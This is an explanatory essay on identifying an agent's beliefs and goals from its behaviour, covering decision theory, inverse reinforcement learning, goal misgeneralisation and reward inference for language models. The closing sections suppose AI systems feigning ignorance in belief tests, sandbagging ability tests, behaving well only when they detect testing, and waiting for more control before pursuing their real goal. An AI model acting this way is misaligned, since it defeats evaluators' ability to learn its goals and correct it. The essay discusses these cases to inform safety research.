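How much this matters depends on what the probabilities are for. According to Tsakas, early decision theorists mostly wanted to predict choices and define subjective probability, and the state-independent version does both. On this view, a belief is only a parameter in a model of someone's choices. But a doctor who wants to know whether the wife is too hopeful needs her actual belief. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) reports the argument that state-independent utility is only a convenient normalisation,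 so the probabilities it gives may differ from the person's beliefs. Economists who fix the reward of an anchor action have the same problem.

Edi Karni and others have proposed ways to get the missing information, such as asking what the person would choose if the probabilities were different. Suppose the wife says that if her husband had a 50% chance of recovering, she would be indifferent between $50 if he recovers and $100 if he doesn't. This means money is worth twice as much to her if he recovers, so her real insurance choice implies that she thinks he has an 82% chance of recovering. But this method relies on her answer about an imaginary situation.

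Jacques Drèze's approach uses what the person would do to influence the outcome, such as how much the wife would pay for better treatment. It works only if the outcome is not yet settled. Jay Lu's approach uses how choices change as the person gets new information, and may need a lot of data because it relies on how often people choose each option.

Tsakas's own method uses only ordinary bets. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, and his wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. We offer her bets on whether he got the drug, and cancel them unless he recovers. If she cares only about his health, then once he has recovered, a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he got the drug. These bets therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug, given that he recovered. A second set, which we cancel if he recovers, reveals how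 likely she thinks it is given that he didn't.

Say the two answers are 0.6 and 0.3. If $x$ is her probability that he recovers, then

$$0.5=0.6\,x+0.3\,(1-x)$$

and $x$ is 2/3. By Bayes' rule, her probability that he would recover on the placebo is 0.4 × (2/3)/0.5 ≈ 0.53, and this is what she would have believed if there had been no trial.

The method requires that the wife not care which treatment her husband got once she knows whether he recovered, and that she think the drug affects his chance of recovery. The first condition would fail if the drug had serious side effects, but it is much easier to defend than the assumption that she values money the same whether or not he can walk.

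### Side bets in a decision process

A softmax agent's beliefs can be read from bets in much the same way. Suppose the agent that takes *a* in state 0 with probability 0.8 believes that *a* would keep it there 30% of the time. We don't know this belief, or the agent's goal. We offer it a one-off bonus for taking *a* now:

| Offer | Probability of *a* | Increase in the log odds of *a* |
| --- | --- | --- |
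| No bonus | 0.80 | – |
| 1 for taking *a* | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| 1 for taking *a*, but only if it stays in state 0 | 0.84 | 0.3 |

The certain bonus raises the log odds by β, and the conditional bonus raises them by β times the probability the agent assigns to the condition. Dividing the second increase, 0.3, by the first, 1.0, gives that probability, so we don't need to know β or the goal. We can repeat this for every transition and then infer the goal with the methods for a known world model.

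This works only if the bonus is worth the same to the agent wherever it ends up, which is Savage's assumption again. If the bonus were worth four times as much in state 0 as in state 1, we would get 0.63 instead of 0.30. The agent must also understand that the offer won't be repeated. Otherwise, the bonus would change the value of being in state 0 later.

### Assuming that the agent is right

Observers usually can't offer bets, so most of them assume rational expectations, meaning that the agent's beliefs match the true transition function. They can then estimate the transitions from data and treat them as known. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption and point out that "model-free" methods of inverse reinforcement learning make it too. These methods never estimate a transition function, but they use the observed transitions as though the agent had expected them.

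The assumption is most plausible for an agent that has done the same thing many times and seen the results. A commuter probably knows how long the usual route takes. But people get feedback mainly about the actions they take. If the commuter wrongly believes that another route is slow, they will avoid it and may never find out.

We also cannot check the assumption by how well the model fits, because some reward $r(s,a)$ fits a softmax policy perfectly whatever the agent believes. We can test the assumption only if we know something about the goal or see the agent in more than one situation.

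To see what can go wrong, return to the softmax agent with β = 5 in the original two-state world, where its only reward is 1 for taking *a* in state 0. Suppose it believes that *b* leads from state 1 to state 0 only 20% of the time, when the true figure is 67%. It then takes *a* in state 1 about 66% of the time, because it thinks *a* is the better way back. An observer who assumes rational expectations, and who correctly knows that *b* has no reward in either state, infers the following:

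| State | Reward for *a* | Inferred reward for *a* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The observer has mistaken the agent's false belief for a preference for *a*. If they use the inferred rewards to plan for the agent, they will take *a* in both states, repeating the agent's mistake even though they know the true transition function. Starting from state 1, this gives the agent 0.59 less than the best plan would. An observer who knew the agent's beliefs would have inferred the correct rewards, 1 and 0, and taken *b* in state 1.

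### Wrong transition functions

Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer attributes to the agent a transition function even slightly different from the one the agent plans with, the inferred reward can have the wrong optimal policies. This holds whichever transition function we use to decide which policies are optimal. The result, their Theorem 62, covers any behavioural model that is unaffected by how reward is redistributed between next states, including all three standard models. A corollary extends it to every agent whose behaviour depends only on its optimal Q-values.

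By the theorem about changed environments, there are two rewards that lead to the same behaviour under the agent's transition function but have different optimal policies under the observer's. The observer sees the same behaviour for both, so any reward they infer has the wrong optimal policies for at least one of them. If we instead judge the inferred reward under a third transition function, the observer's own method already does not rule out rewards with different optimal policies under that function.

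By Theorem 73, we can't guarantee that the inferred reward is even roughly right. However close the two transition functions are, we can't guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate call a distance of 0.5 very large, since it means the two rewards are almost unrelated.

As with changed environments, the worst cases involve large rewards that nearly cancel. Suppose the agent takes *a* in state 0, and gets 700 if it stays there but loses 300 if it leaves. The true probability of staying is 0.30, so the average reward is zero. An agent that believes the probability is 0.31 expects an average of 10 and acts on that expectation. An observer who assumes the agent believes 0.30 will conclude that it gets about 10 from *a* in some other way. The size of this mistake is the 0.01 error in the belief times the gap of 1,000 between the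 two outcomes. If no outcome is much better or worse than another, small errors in the belief cause only small mistakes of this kind.

If the reward has the form $r(s,a)$ and Batra's formula connects the world the agent believes in to the one the observer assumes, the inferred reward still has the right optimal policies in the assumed world, even if the two worlds differ greatly.

### Tennis players' beliefs

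We can test rational expectations if we already know the goal. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) does this with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. The server aims each serve to the receiver's left or right, or at the body. The relevant beliefs are about the chance that each kind of serve lands in, and the chance of winning the rally if it does. Both chances can depend on the score and on where the server aimed previous serves.

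In all ten pairings of top tennis players that Anderson and colleagues studied most closely, the server could have won more often by aiming differently. Rafael Nadal won 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic, and the best strategy would have raised this to about 92% if Djokovic hadn't adapted.

The players might fail to do this because they plan badly or because they have false beliefs. Anderson and colleagues compared three models, in which the server plans to the end of the game, to the end of the current point, or only for the current serve. With accurate beliefs, a server who planned only to the end of the point would do almost as well as one who planned the whole game. Roger Federer would win about 89% of his service games against Nadal either way, compared with the 80% he actually won. Short-sightedness therefore explains little of the loss, and Anderson and colleagues attribute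 most of it to false beliefs.

Knowing the goal isn't enough to identify these beliefs. The model has 324 combinations of score and recent serves, and a completely flexible version would need 4,536 numbers for each pair of players. Anderson and colleagues instead describe the beliefs with 32 numbers, chosen to fit both the player's serves and the actual results of those serves. In effect, they look for beliefs that explain the player's choices while staying as close as possible to the truth.

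The inferred beliefs also depend on how far ahead we assume the player thinks. Nadal won 79% of his service games against Federer. If we assume he planned the whole game, we infer from his serves that he expected to win only 64% of them, but if we assume he thought only about the current point, we infer 81%. The second estimate is much more believable, but we can say so only because we have an idea of what a top player is likely to believe about himself.

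The goal may also be less simple than it looks. A player who enjoys hitting aces, or wants to save energy for the next set, might knowingly choose a serve that is less likely to win the game. The method would treat this choice as evidence of a false belief.

It may sometimes be simpler to ask people what they believe. An economist can then use their stated probabilities in place of the true transition function. This replaces the assumption of rational expectations with the assumption that people report their beliefs accurately and act on them.

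### Learning beliefs first and goals second

An observer can also learn an agent's beliefs from tasks with known goals, then use them to infer its goals in other tasks. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents an algorithm for this. It assumes the agent follows a softmax policy over soft Q-values, and searches for the transition function that makes the agent's actions in the tasks with known goals most likely.

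Observing someone on one task with a known goal usually isn't enough to infer their beliefs. If they are trying to reach a target, we can explain a lot of what they do by assuming they believe every action leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues rule out such explanations by using several tasks, because one set of beliefs then has to explain the person's behaviour in all of them. They can also assume that the person is confused only about the controls, and so believes each action has the effect of some other real action or a mixture of real actions.

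In a simulated gridworld, Reddy and colleagues found that standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to infer the goals of agents with false beliefs, but succeeded when it used the beliefs their algorithm had learned. Learning the beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. They note that their algorithm can run without known rewards, but that the right beliefs are then usually too hard to find.

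Reddy and colleagues also tested the algorithm on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The game had nine possible landing sites, so the players had nine known goals. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity, and the algorithm inferred that they were playing a slower version of the game. Reddy and colleagues then had a computer work out where each player expected to go next and choose the thrusters that would actually take the lander there. Players landed successfully much more often with this help. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

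This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Someone with slow reactions may know exactly how fast the game runs and still play as though it were slower. The help also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which would probably make landing easier whatever the player believed.

*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applies a similar idea to foraging, where an animal might believe that two sources of food are linked when they aren't. The method can detect this superstition only if the researcher included it among the possible beliefs.

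### How many known goals are enough

For a softmax agent with a known β and discount factor, we can say exactly when this two-stage approach works. Suppose the agent has the same beliefs throughout, and we see its full policy for several known rewards $r_i(s,a)$. Let $P$ and $\tilde P$ be two possible beliefs that both explain all of these policies, and let $V_i$ and $\tilde V_i$ be the soft values that they imply. By the softmax formula,

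$$V_i(s)-\gamma P_{s,a}V_i=\tilde V_i(s)-\gamma\tilde P_{s,a}\tilde V_i$$

because both sides equal $r_i(s,a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$, which we know. The equation also holds if we replace both value functions by the same constant.

Suppose a world has $S$ states and we know $S-1$ goals whose value functions, together with a constant function, are linearly independent. Then a single matrix $L$ turns every $V_i$ into $\tilde V_i$ and leaves constants unchanged, and the equation extends to every function of the state. This is the relation in Batra's theorem. So the known goals determine the agent's beliefs up to a family of worlds in which it would behave identically for every reward $r(s,a)$.

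The ambiguity that remains therefore can't affect what we infer about a new goal of this form. With 10 states, nine suitable known goals are enough. In the two-state world, one is enough. If we watch the agent with the false belief about *b* pursue its usual reward, and we know that reward, we can't tell whether it believes the following:

| State | Action | Agent's belief about moving to state 0 | Another belief that fits |
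| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | *a* | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0 | *b* | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 1 | *a* | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | *b* | 0.20 | 0.31 |

But if the agent switches to an unknown goal, we infer the same set of possible rewards whichever of these beliefs we use.

That set still contains every reward that differs from the true one by potential shaping, and the shaping depends on the agent's beliefs. If those beliefs are false, a helper planning for the agent in the real world uses the reward under a different transition function. Suppose we correctly learn that the agent thinks *b* leads from state 1 to state 0 only 20% of the time, but infer its usual reward with shaping of $h$ = (5, 0). In the real world, this reward is equivalent to the true one with a penalty of 1.88 for taking *b* in state 1, so the helper would wrongly take *a* there. To avoid this, we also need to know the reward of one action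 in each state, or have other information that rules out the shaping.

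## What the ambiguities mean for learning an AI system's goals

An observer who wants to learn an AI system's goal usually doesn't know its beliefs either. But unlike an economist who studies commuters, they can restart the system, give it instructions and put it in any situation they can simulate. Its developers can also read its weights and training data. These advantages remove only some of the ambiguities.

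### Each inference assumes the other

An observer can use betting goals to recover a system's world model if the system tries to carry out its instructions. If the observer knows the world model, they can use inverse reinforcement learning to recover the system's goal. The observer could try to combine these methods, using bets to learn what the system believes and then using those beliefs to infer what it wants when it has no instructions. But the bets reveal its beliefs only if it wants to win them, and the observer doesn't yet know what it wants. The weaker condition that Richens and colleagues use for subjective beliefs has the same problem, because it still assumes that the system is trying to achieve the observer's goal.

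Suppose an observer of the two-state world again wants to know how often *b* leads from state 1 to state 0. The true answer is 67%, and the system knows it. The instruction has the same two options as before: take *a* now and then return to state 0 on at most $k$ of ten tries, or take *b* now and return on more than $k$. But this system also likes taking *a*. If carrying out the instruction is worth 1 to it and taking *a* now is worth $c$, it takes *a* whenever

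$$\Pr(X\le k)+c>\Pr(X>k)$$

where $X$ is the number of returns.

| Worth of taking *a* now ($c$) | Lowest $k$ at which the system takes *a* | Chance the observer infers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.40 |
| More than 1 | 0 | 0 |

When $c$ is 0.9, the system makes every bet as a perfect agent would in a world where the chance was 0.40, so its bets look entirely sensible.

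Suppose the observer now watches the system act without instructions, and it behaves like our softmax agent with β = 5, whose only reward is 1 for taking *a* in state 0. In state 1 it prefers *b* by 0.155, because *b* is more likely to lead back to state 0. The observer wrongly thinks both actions lead to state 0 40% of the time. If they also know that *b* has no reward, they will conclude that the system dislikes taking *a* in state 1, with a reward of −0.155. If *b*'s true chance of leading to state 0 later falls to 25%, a planner using the inferred rewards would still take *b* in state 1. Starting from that state, the system would get 0.44 less reward than if the planner took *a*.

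The observer could catch this system by swapping the first actions, so that *b* goes with "at most $k$". The system would then seem to believe the chance was 0.90, and the two answers can't both be right. But a system that wanted to seem ignorant could bet as though the chance were 0.40 however the observer arranged the options.

Watching the outcomes helps more. At $k$ = 4, the system chooses an option that fails 93% of the time, so the observer would soon see that something was wrong. But they still wouldn't know whether the system had a false belief or a different goal.

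### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

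Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. In one example, the designers specified the reward correctly, but reaching the coin and reaching the right end earned the same reward in every training level, so training could have produced either goal.

An observer who watched the finished agent on those levels couldn't have told which goal it had learned, because the two goals differ only in levels the agent never encountered. This is the ambiguity about states an agent never visits. Langosco and colleagues relate it to what Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability, where two goals fit everything the agent has done but would lead to different behaviour in some other situation. Changing the scale of a reward, by contrast, doesn't change an optimal agent's behaviour in any situation.

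Since the goals come apart elsewhere, the right test can separate them.

| Level | Agent that wants the coin | Agent that wants to go right | Agent that wants to reach the wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin at the right end, as in training | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| End wall that the agent can walk through | Goes to the coin | Keeps going | Stops at the wall |

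Langosco and colleagues also ran the last test. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which fits the goal "go right" but not "reach the wall".

But each test separates only the goals that its designer has thought of. The goal "see new parts of the level" would also fit these results. The agents picked up the coin slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see it would. That might reflect a weak interest in coins, though *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, suggests that such a difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

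Sometimes the training doesn't even determine what the right answer is. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training made colour more important than shape.

The agent can also adopt a means as its goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They rewarded it for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Inverse reinforcement learning on the original mazes could easily have produced a reward for opening chests, which would have predicted the wrong behaviour in the new ones.

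More varied training greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels was enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and reported that agents could find coins anywhere if the training coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of the level. The problem was harder to fix in a maze where the designers placed the reward at random within a region in one corner. The agent kept using the location as a guide until that region was quite large.

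### Inferring what a language model was trained for

Language models are easier to study if we treat a model's whole answer to a prompt as a single action. No later state matters then, so there is no transition function to get wrong. Potential shaping only adds the same constant to the reward of every answer to a given prompt. This simplification doesn't cover agents that take many steps, because their beliefs about the consequences of their actions matter.

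Researchers have mostly studied models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually trained on people's judgements. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) instead used a toxicity classifier as the reward model for two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They looked for a reward that scored non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original. The rewards they found distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

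This shows that the method can learn to recognise toxicity when researchers direct it towards toxicity. It is weaker evidence that the method could find an objective nobody suspected.

They also used the inferred rewards to retrain the original models. The smaller model's probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the inferred reward and to 6.7% with the true one. The larger model's fell from 23.7% to 22.3% with the inferred reward and to 22.2% with the true one. Because the true reward hardly changed the larger model's behaviour, the close match there is only weak evidence that the inferred reward was accurate.

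Eight of the rewards for the smaller model performed about equally well, though some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded clean text. Part of this difference may be harmless, since adding a constant to a reward can turn a penalty on toxic text into a bonus for clean text.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) keeps a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. The width of that distribution shows how much ambiguity remains. The paper assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text. The inferred reward was higher for the detoxified model's answer than for the original model's 75% of the time with a 1-billion-parameter model and 77% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. On a second task, helpfulness, the figure was 73% for both sizes.

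Their main evidence that they reduced the ambiguity is that the distribution narrowed over five rounds of data. The logarithm of its volume was −196 after a single-round analysis and −897 after five rounds, while accuracy stayed at about 75%. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so if both analyses used the same data, the extra narrowing came from the approximations in the method. A narrow distribution also can't show that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features.

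Training models on the rewards was a more convincing test. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The first reward was good enough to compare ordinary answers but not to train on, because training pushed the model towards strange answers that the reward scored too highly. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to shrink the set of possible rewards by focusing on pairs of answers that the current reward ranks wrongly or with low confidence.

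Most developers also penalise the model for moving too far from the original one. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_E$ the trained one and λ the strength of the penalty, perfect training would give

$$R(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, where $Z(x)$ is a number that depends only on the prompt. The reward is therefore unique up to scale and a constant for each prompt. This is a real advantage of knowing how the developers trained the model. But the formula closely resembles the trivial estimator of the previous section, with the original model as the starting point. It describes how training changed the model's answers, and any change at all has such a description.

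Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, estimate this reward by training a network to distinguish the trained model's answer from four answers by the original model. In tests on models trained with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. They also trained new models on the inferred rewards. A judge comparing these with the originally trained models preferred the new ones 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. A method that never builds a separate reward model reproduced the behaviour slightly better, so reproducing the behaviour doesn't show that a method has found the model's goal.

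The inferred reward was useful for finding flaws. Beigi and colleagues broke it down into features and looked for those that were unusually active in answers known to exploit the reward model. For answers that were too long, they found 22 such features, including ones for repetition and unnecessary caveats. Training against the features linked to excessive caution reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. But the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the flaw, so it works best on problems people already know about.

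All three studies checked their inferences against the reward used in training. By that standard, inferring "reach the coin" from the CoinRun agent would have counted as fully correct. To find out whether a language model learned its training reward or something that usually went with it, we have to test it where the two differ. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) lists this as a key open question: when can we identify a model's reward from its behaviour, and how much harder does this become as conditions change?

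### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Even if we know a system's goal, we may not be able to predict what it will do in an environment where we haven't watched it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much we can predict. They assume that we observe the system's decisions, their consequences and how good each outcome is by the system's own standard. They also assume that the system is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where we observe it. Finally, they assume that it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its own causal model.

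Their example is a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In the observed population, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Treatment 1 works for all of them, and treatment 0 works for half. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will the system choose?

We can't rule out either choice, even though treatment 1 seems the obvious one, because we don't know what the system believes about the other 60% of patients. Whatever made their blood pressure different might also affect how the treatments work once the drug has changed it. The system might therefore believe that treatment 1 will work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 0 for anywhere from 20% to 80%. Treatment 1's success rate could be anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than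 treatment 0's to 80 points higher. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit the observed data equally well. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, the rates are 40% and 80%.

The prediction becomes certain if the new conditions are common enough in the old environment. Let $p$ be the share of observed patients who already have the relevant blood pressure, and keep the success rates among them the same. Treatment 1's lead is then at least

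$$p-\big(0.5\,p+1-p\big)=1.5\,p-1$$

which is positive if $p$ is above two thirds. Watching the system in more environments can also narrow the range.

If the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, we can't rule out any decision (Theorem 3). Knowing how common each blood pressure level is in the new population helps a little. If 90% of patients are at the level in question, treatment 1 can't be more than 0.55 worse than treatment 0 for those patients, in the system's view.

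Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the system's beliefs about the observed environment can be off by 0.1 in total variation distance, the lower limit on treatment 1's lead falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the system instead pursues its own measure of health, which counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients that the real measure does, the limit is −0.64. If we know nothing about how its measure relates to the real one, the limit is −1, which guarantees nothing.

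So we can sometimes rule out a dangerous decision without looking inside the system, but only if we already know its goal or something that stays close to it. These bounds therefore can't solve the problem of learning the goal. The same framework shows that we can't tell from behaviour whether a system considers its own decisions unfair, if fairness depends on what would have happened had the person belonged to another group. This is because any behaviour is consistent with the system believing that group membership makes no difference.

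### Whether there is a goal to find

A method that looks for the best-fitting goal will return one even for a system that has none. Richens and colleagues point out that random choices may fit some combination of beliefs and goals. A good fit is therefore not enough to show that a system has a goal, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure whether it is pursuing one.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with some allowance for mistakes, than by assuming that all actions are equally likely. For a single choice between two actions, a system scores 1 bit if it always takes the better one, 0.53 bits if it does so 90% of the time, and 0 if it chooses at random.

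If we don't know the goal, we can search for the one with the highest score, but the result depends on which goals we allow. If we allow every reward $r(s,a)$, the trivial reward predicts any softmax policy perfectly, and the score measures only how predictable the system is. For example, a machine that always takes *b* because a button is stuck would get the highest possible score.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) ask instead whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. A sparse reward can't specify an action for every state, so requiring sparsity excludes the trivial reward in a large world. They tested the idea in toy decision processes.

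Langosco and colleagues calculate the probability that a path through a grid came from an agent heading for some square rather than a device following a fixed rule. When the path led efficiently to where the goal used to be, this probability was above 99.9%. When the path got stuck after a change in the starting point, it was 7%. The method can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. However, it needs a list of possible goals, which is easy to write for a small grid and much harder for a language model.

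*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. Full use scores 1 and random performance scores 0. In one task, the model builds towers out of blocks. A model that measures blocks badly won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it builds the best tower it can from its measurements.

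A model may score low because it has no goal or because it is pursuing a different one. A high score can also be misleading, because the researchers have to estimate the model's abilities from its performance, and a model that also held back on the ability tests could appear to be doing its best. Like the betting goals, this measure needs some tasks on which we can trust the system to try.

### Evidence from inside the system

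Two systems can behave alike for different reasons, and their internal workings might reveal the difference. If we could find where a system stores its beliefs and where it stores its goal, we could read them separately instead of assuming one to infer the other.

The CoinRun agent shows how this can go wrong. Besides its policy, it had a critic that estimated the value of each state. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no noticeable difference.

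That seems to agree with the agent's behaviour. But when the agent could walk through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the agent kept going. Someone who treated the critic's estimates as the agent's goal would have predicted that it would stop there, and been wrong all 114 times. The estimates were part of the agent and looked like a goal, but they didn't control its actions, because the critic only helps to train the policy.

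To check that an internal representation matters, researchers usually change it and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. Suppose someone alters a pattern of activity in an agent that collects coins, and the agent then goes to a gem. The change may have made it want gems or made it believe that the gem is a coin. To find out which, they would have to change something else, such as what the agent sees or what it has to do, and check which explanation still fits its behaviour.

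Richens and colleagues warn of a similar problem with evidence for world models. Researchers who test for a world model by altering it expect the agent to act sensibly on the altered model, which comes close to assuming that the agent had a world model in the first place. When researchers train a separate network, called a probe, to read beliefs out of a system, it can also be unclear whether the system or the probe computed those beliefs.

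Some researchers now combine internal and behavioural evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes an agent's environment, gives it tasks with several goals, and probes its internal representations. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses tasks with known sub-goals. Another language model judges whether what the researchers read out of the model, or what it writes after they intervene, matches the intended sub-goal. Known sub-goals are a sensible place to start because researchers can check their results against them, which they cannot do with a hidden goal. It is harder to show that a method that works on sub-goals from the prompt also works on goals that training produced by accident.

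### Evidence from training and from what the system says

Training records can show what a system has had a chance to learn. A list of the CoinRun levels would have shown that the coin was always at the right end, so the agent could have learned either "reach the coin" or "go right". It wouldn't have shown which, but it would have suggested moving the coin to find out. The records also show which algorithm the developers used, which gives some support for a behavioural model we would otherwise have to assume.

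*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) uses snapshots of a model saved during training. Its method, Obj-Disco, looks for objectives that people can describe in ordinary language and on which the model's scores change predictably from one snapshot to the next. It found conciseness for models trained to summarise, and logic for models trained to write code. The method could uncover an objective that nobody had thought to test.

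But when two objectives coincide in training, the agent's performance on both will improve together. As the CoinRun agent got better at the training levels, it reached the coin and the right end more often, so the snapshots would have shown the same trend for both.

The simplest way to get evidence about a system's goals is to ask what it wants. An honest and accurate answer could distinguish between goals that fit its past behaviour equally well, and could also tell us about its beliefs. But answering is itself an action, so if training rewards the system for saying that it wants to help, it may learn to say so whatever its goal is. The system might also be honest but wrong about itself. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models' explanations of their answers can misrepresent the real reasons.

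We can treat what a system says about its goals as a prediction of its behaviour. If the CoinRun agent could talk and told us it wanted the coin, we could move the coin and check. If it correctly predicted its own behaviour in many such tests, we would have some reason to believe what it said about situations we hadn't tried, unless it had a reason to mislead us about exactly those.

### What more testing could achieve

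Optimists can point out that we rarely need to know a system's exact goal. Potential shaping is harmless if the environment stays the same, and a few well-chosen environments can remove much of the ambiguity that matters when the environment changes. In CoinRun, 2% of levels made a large difference. Developers can run far more tests on an AI system than anyone could run on a person, and can keep watching it after release.

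Richens and colleagues also suggest extracting a world model from a capable system and using it to check whether the system's plans are safe, even in areas where people have no good model of their own. This could help a great deal, provided that the system really was trying to achieve the goals used to extract the model.

Sceptics can reply that a mistake about the goal matters most in situations that testers can't safely create, such as a system having real control of a power grid. Also, if a system can tell when someone is testing it, "reach the coin" and "reach the coin during tests" lead to the same behaviour in every test, just as "reach the coin" and "go right" did in every training level.

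Making tests harder to distinguish from real use would help, as would evidence from inside the system about whether it can tell them apart. Developers can also give a system more responsibility in small steps, so that its behavior in real use shows which of the two goals it has while mistakes still do little harm. This works if the system acts on its real goal as soon as it is in real use, but a system that waited until it had more control would pass all the early steps.
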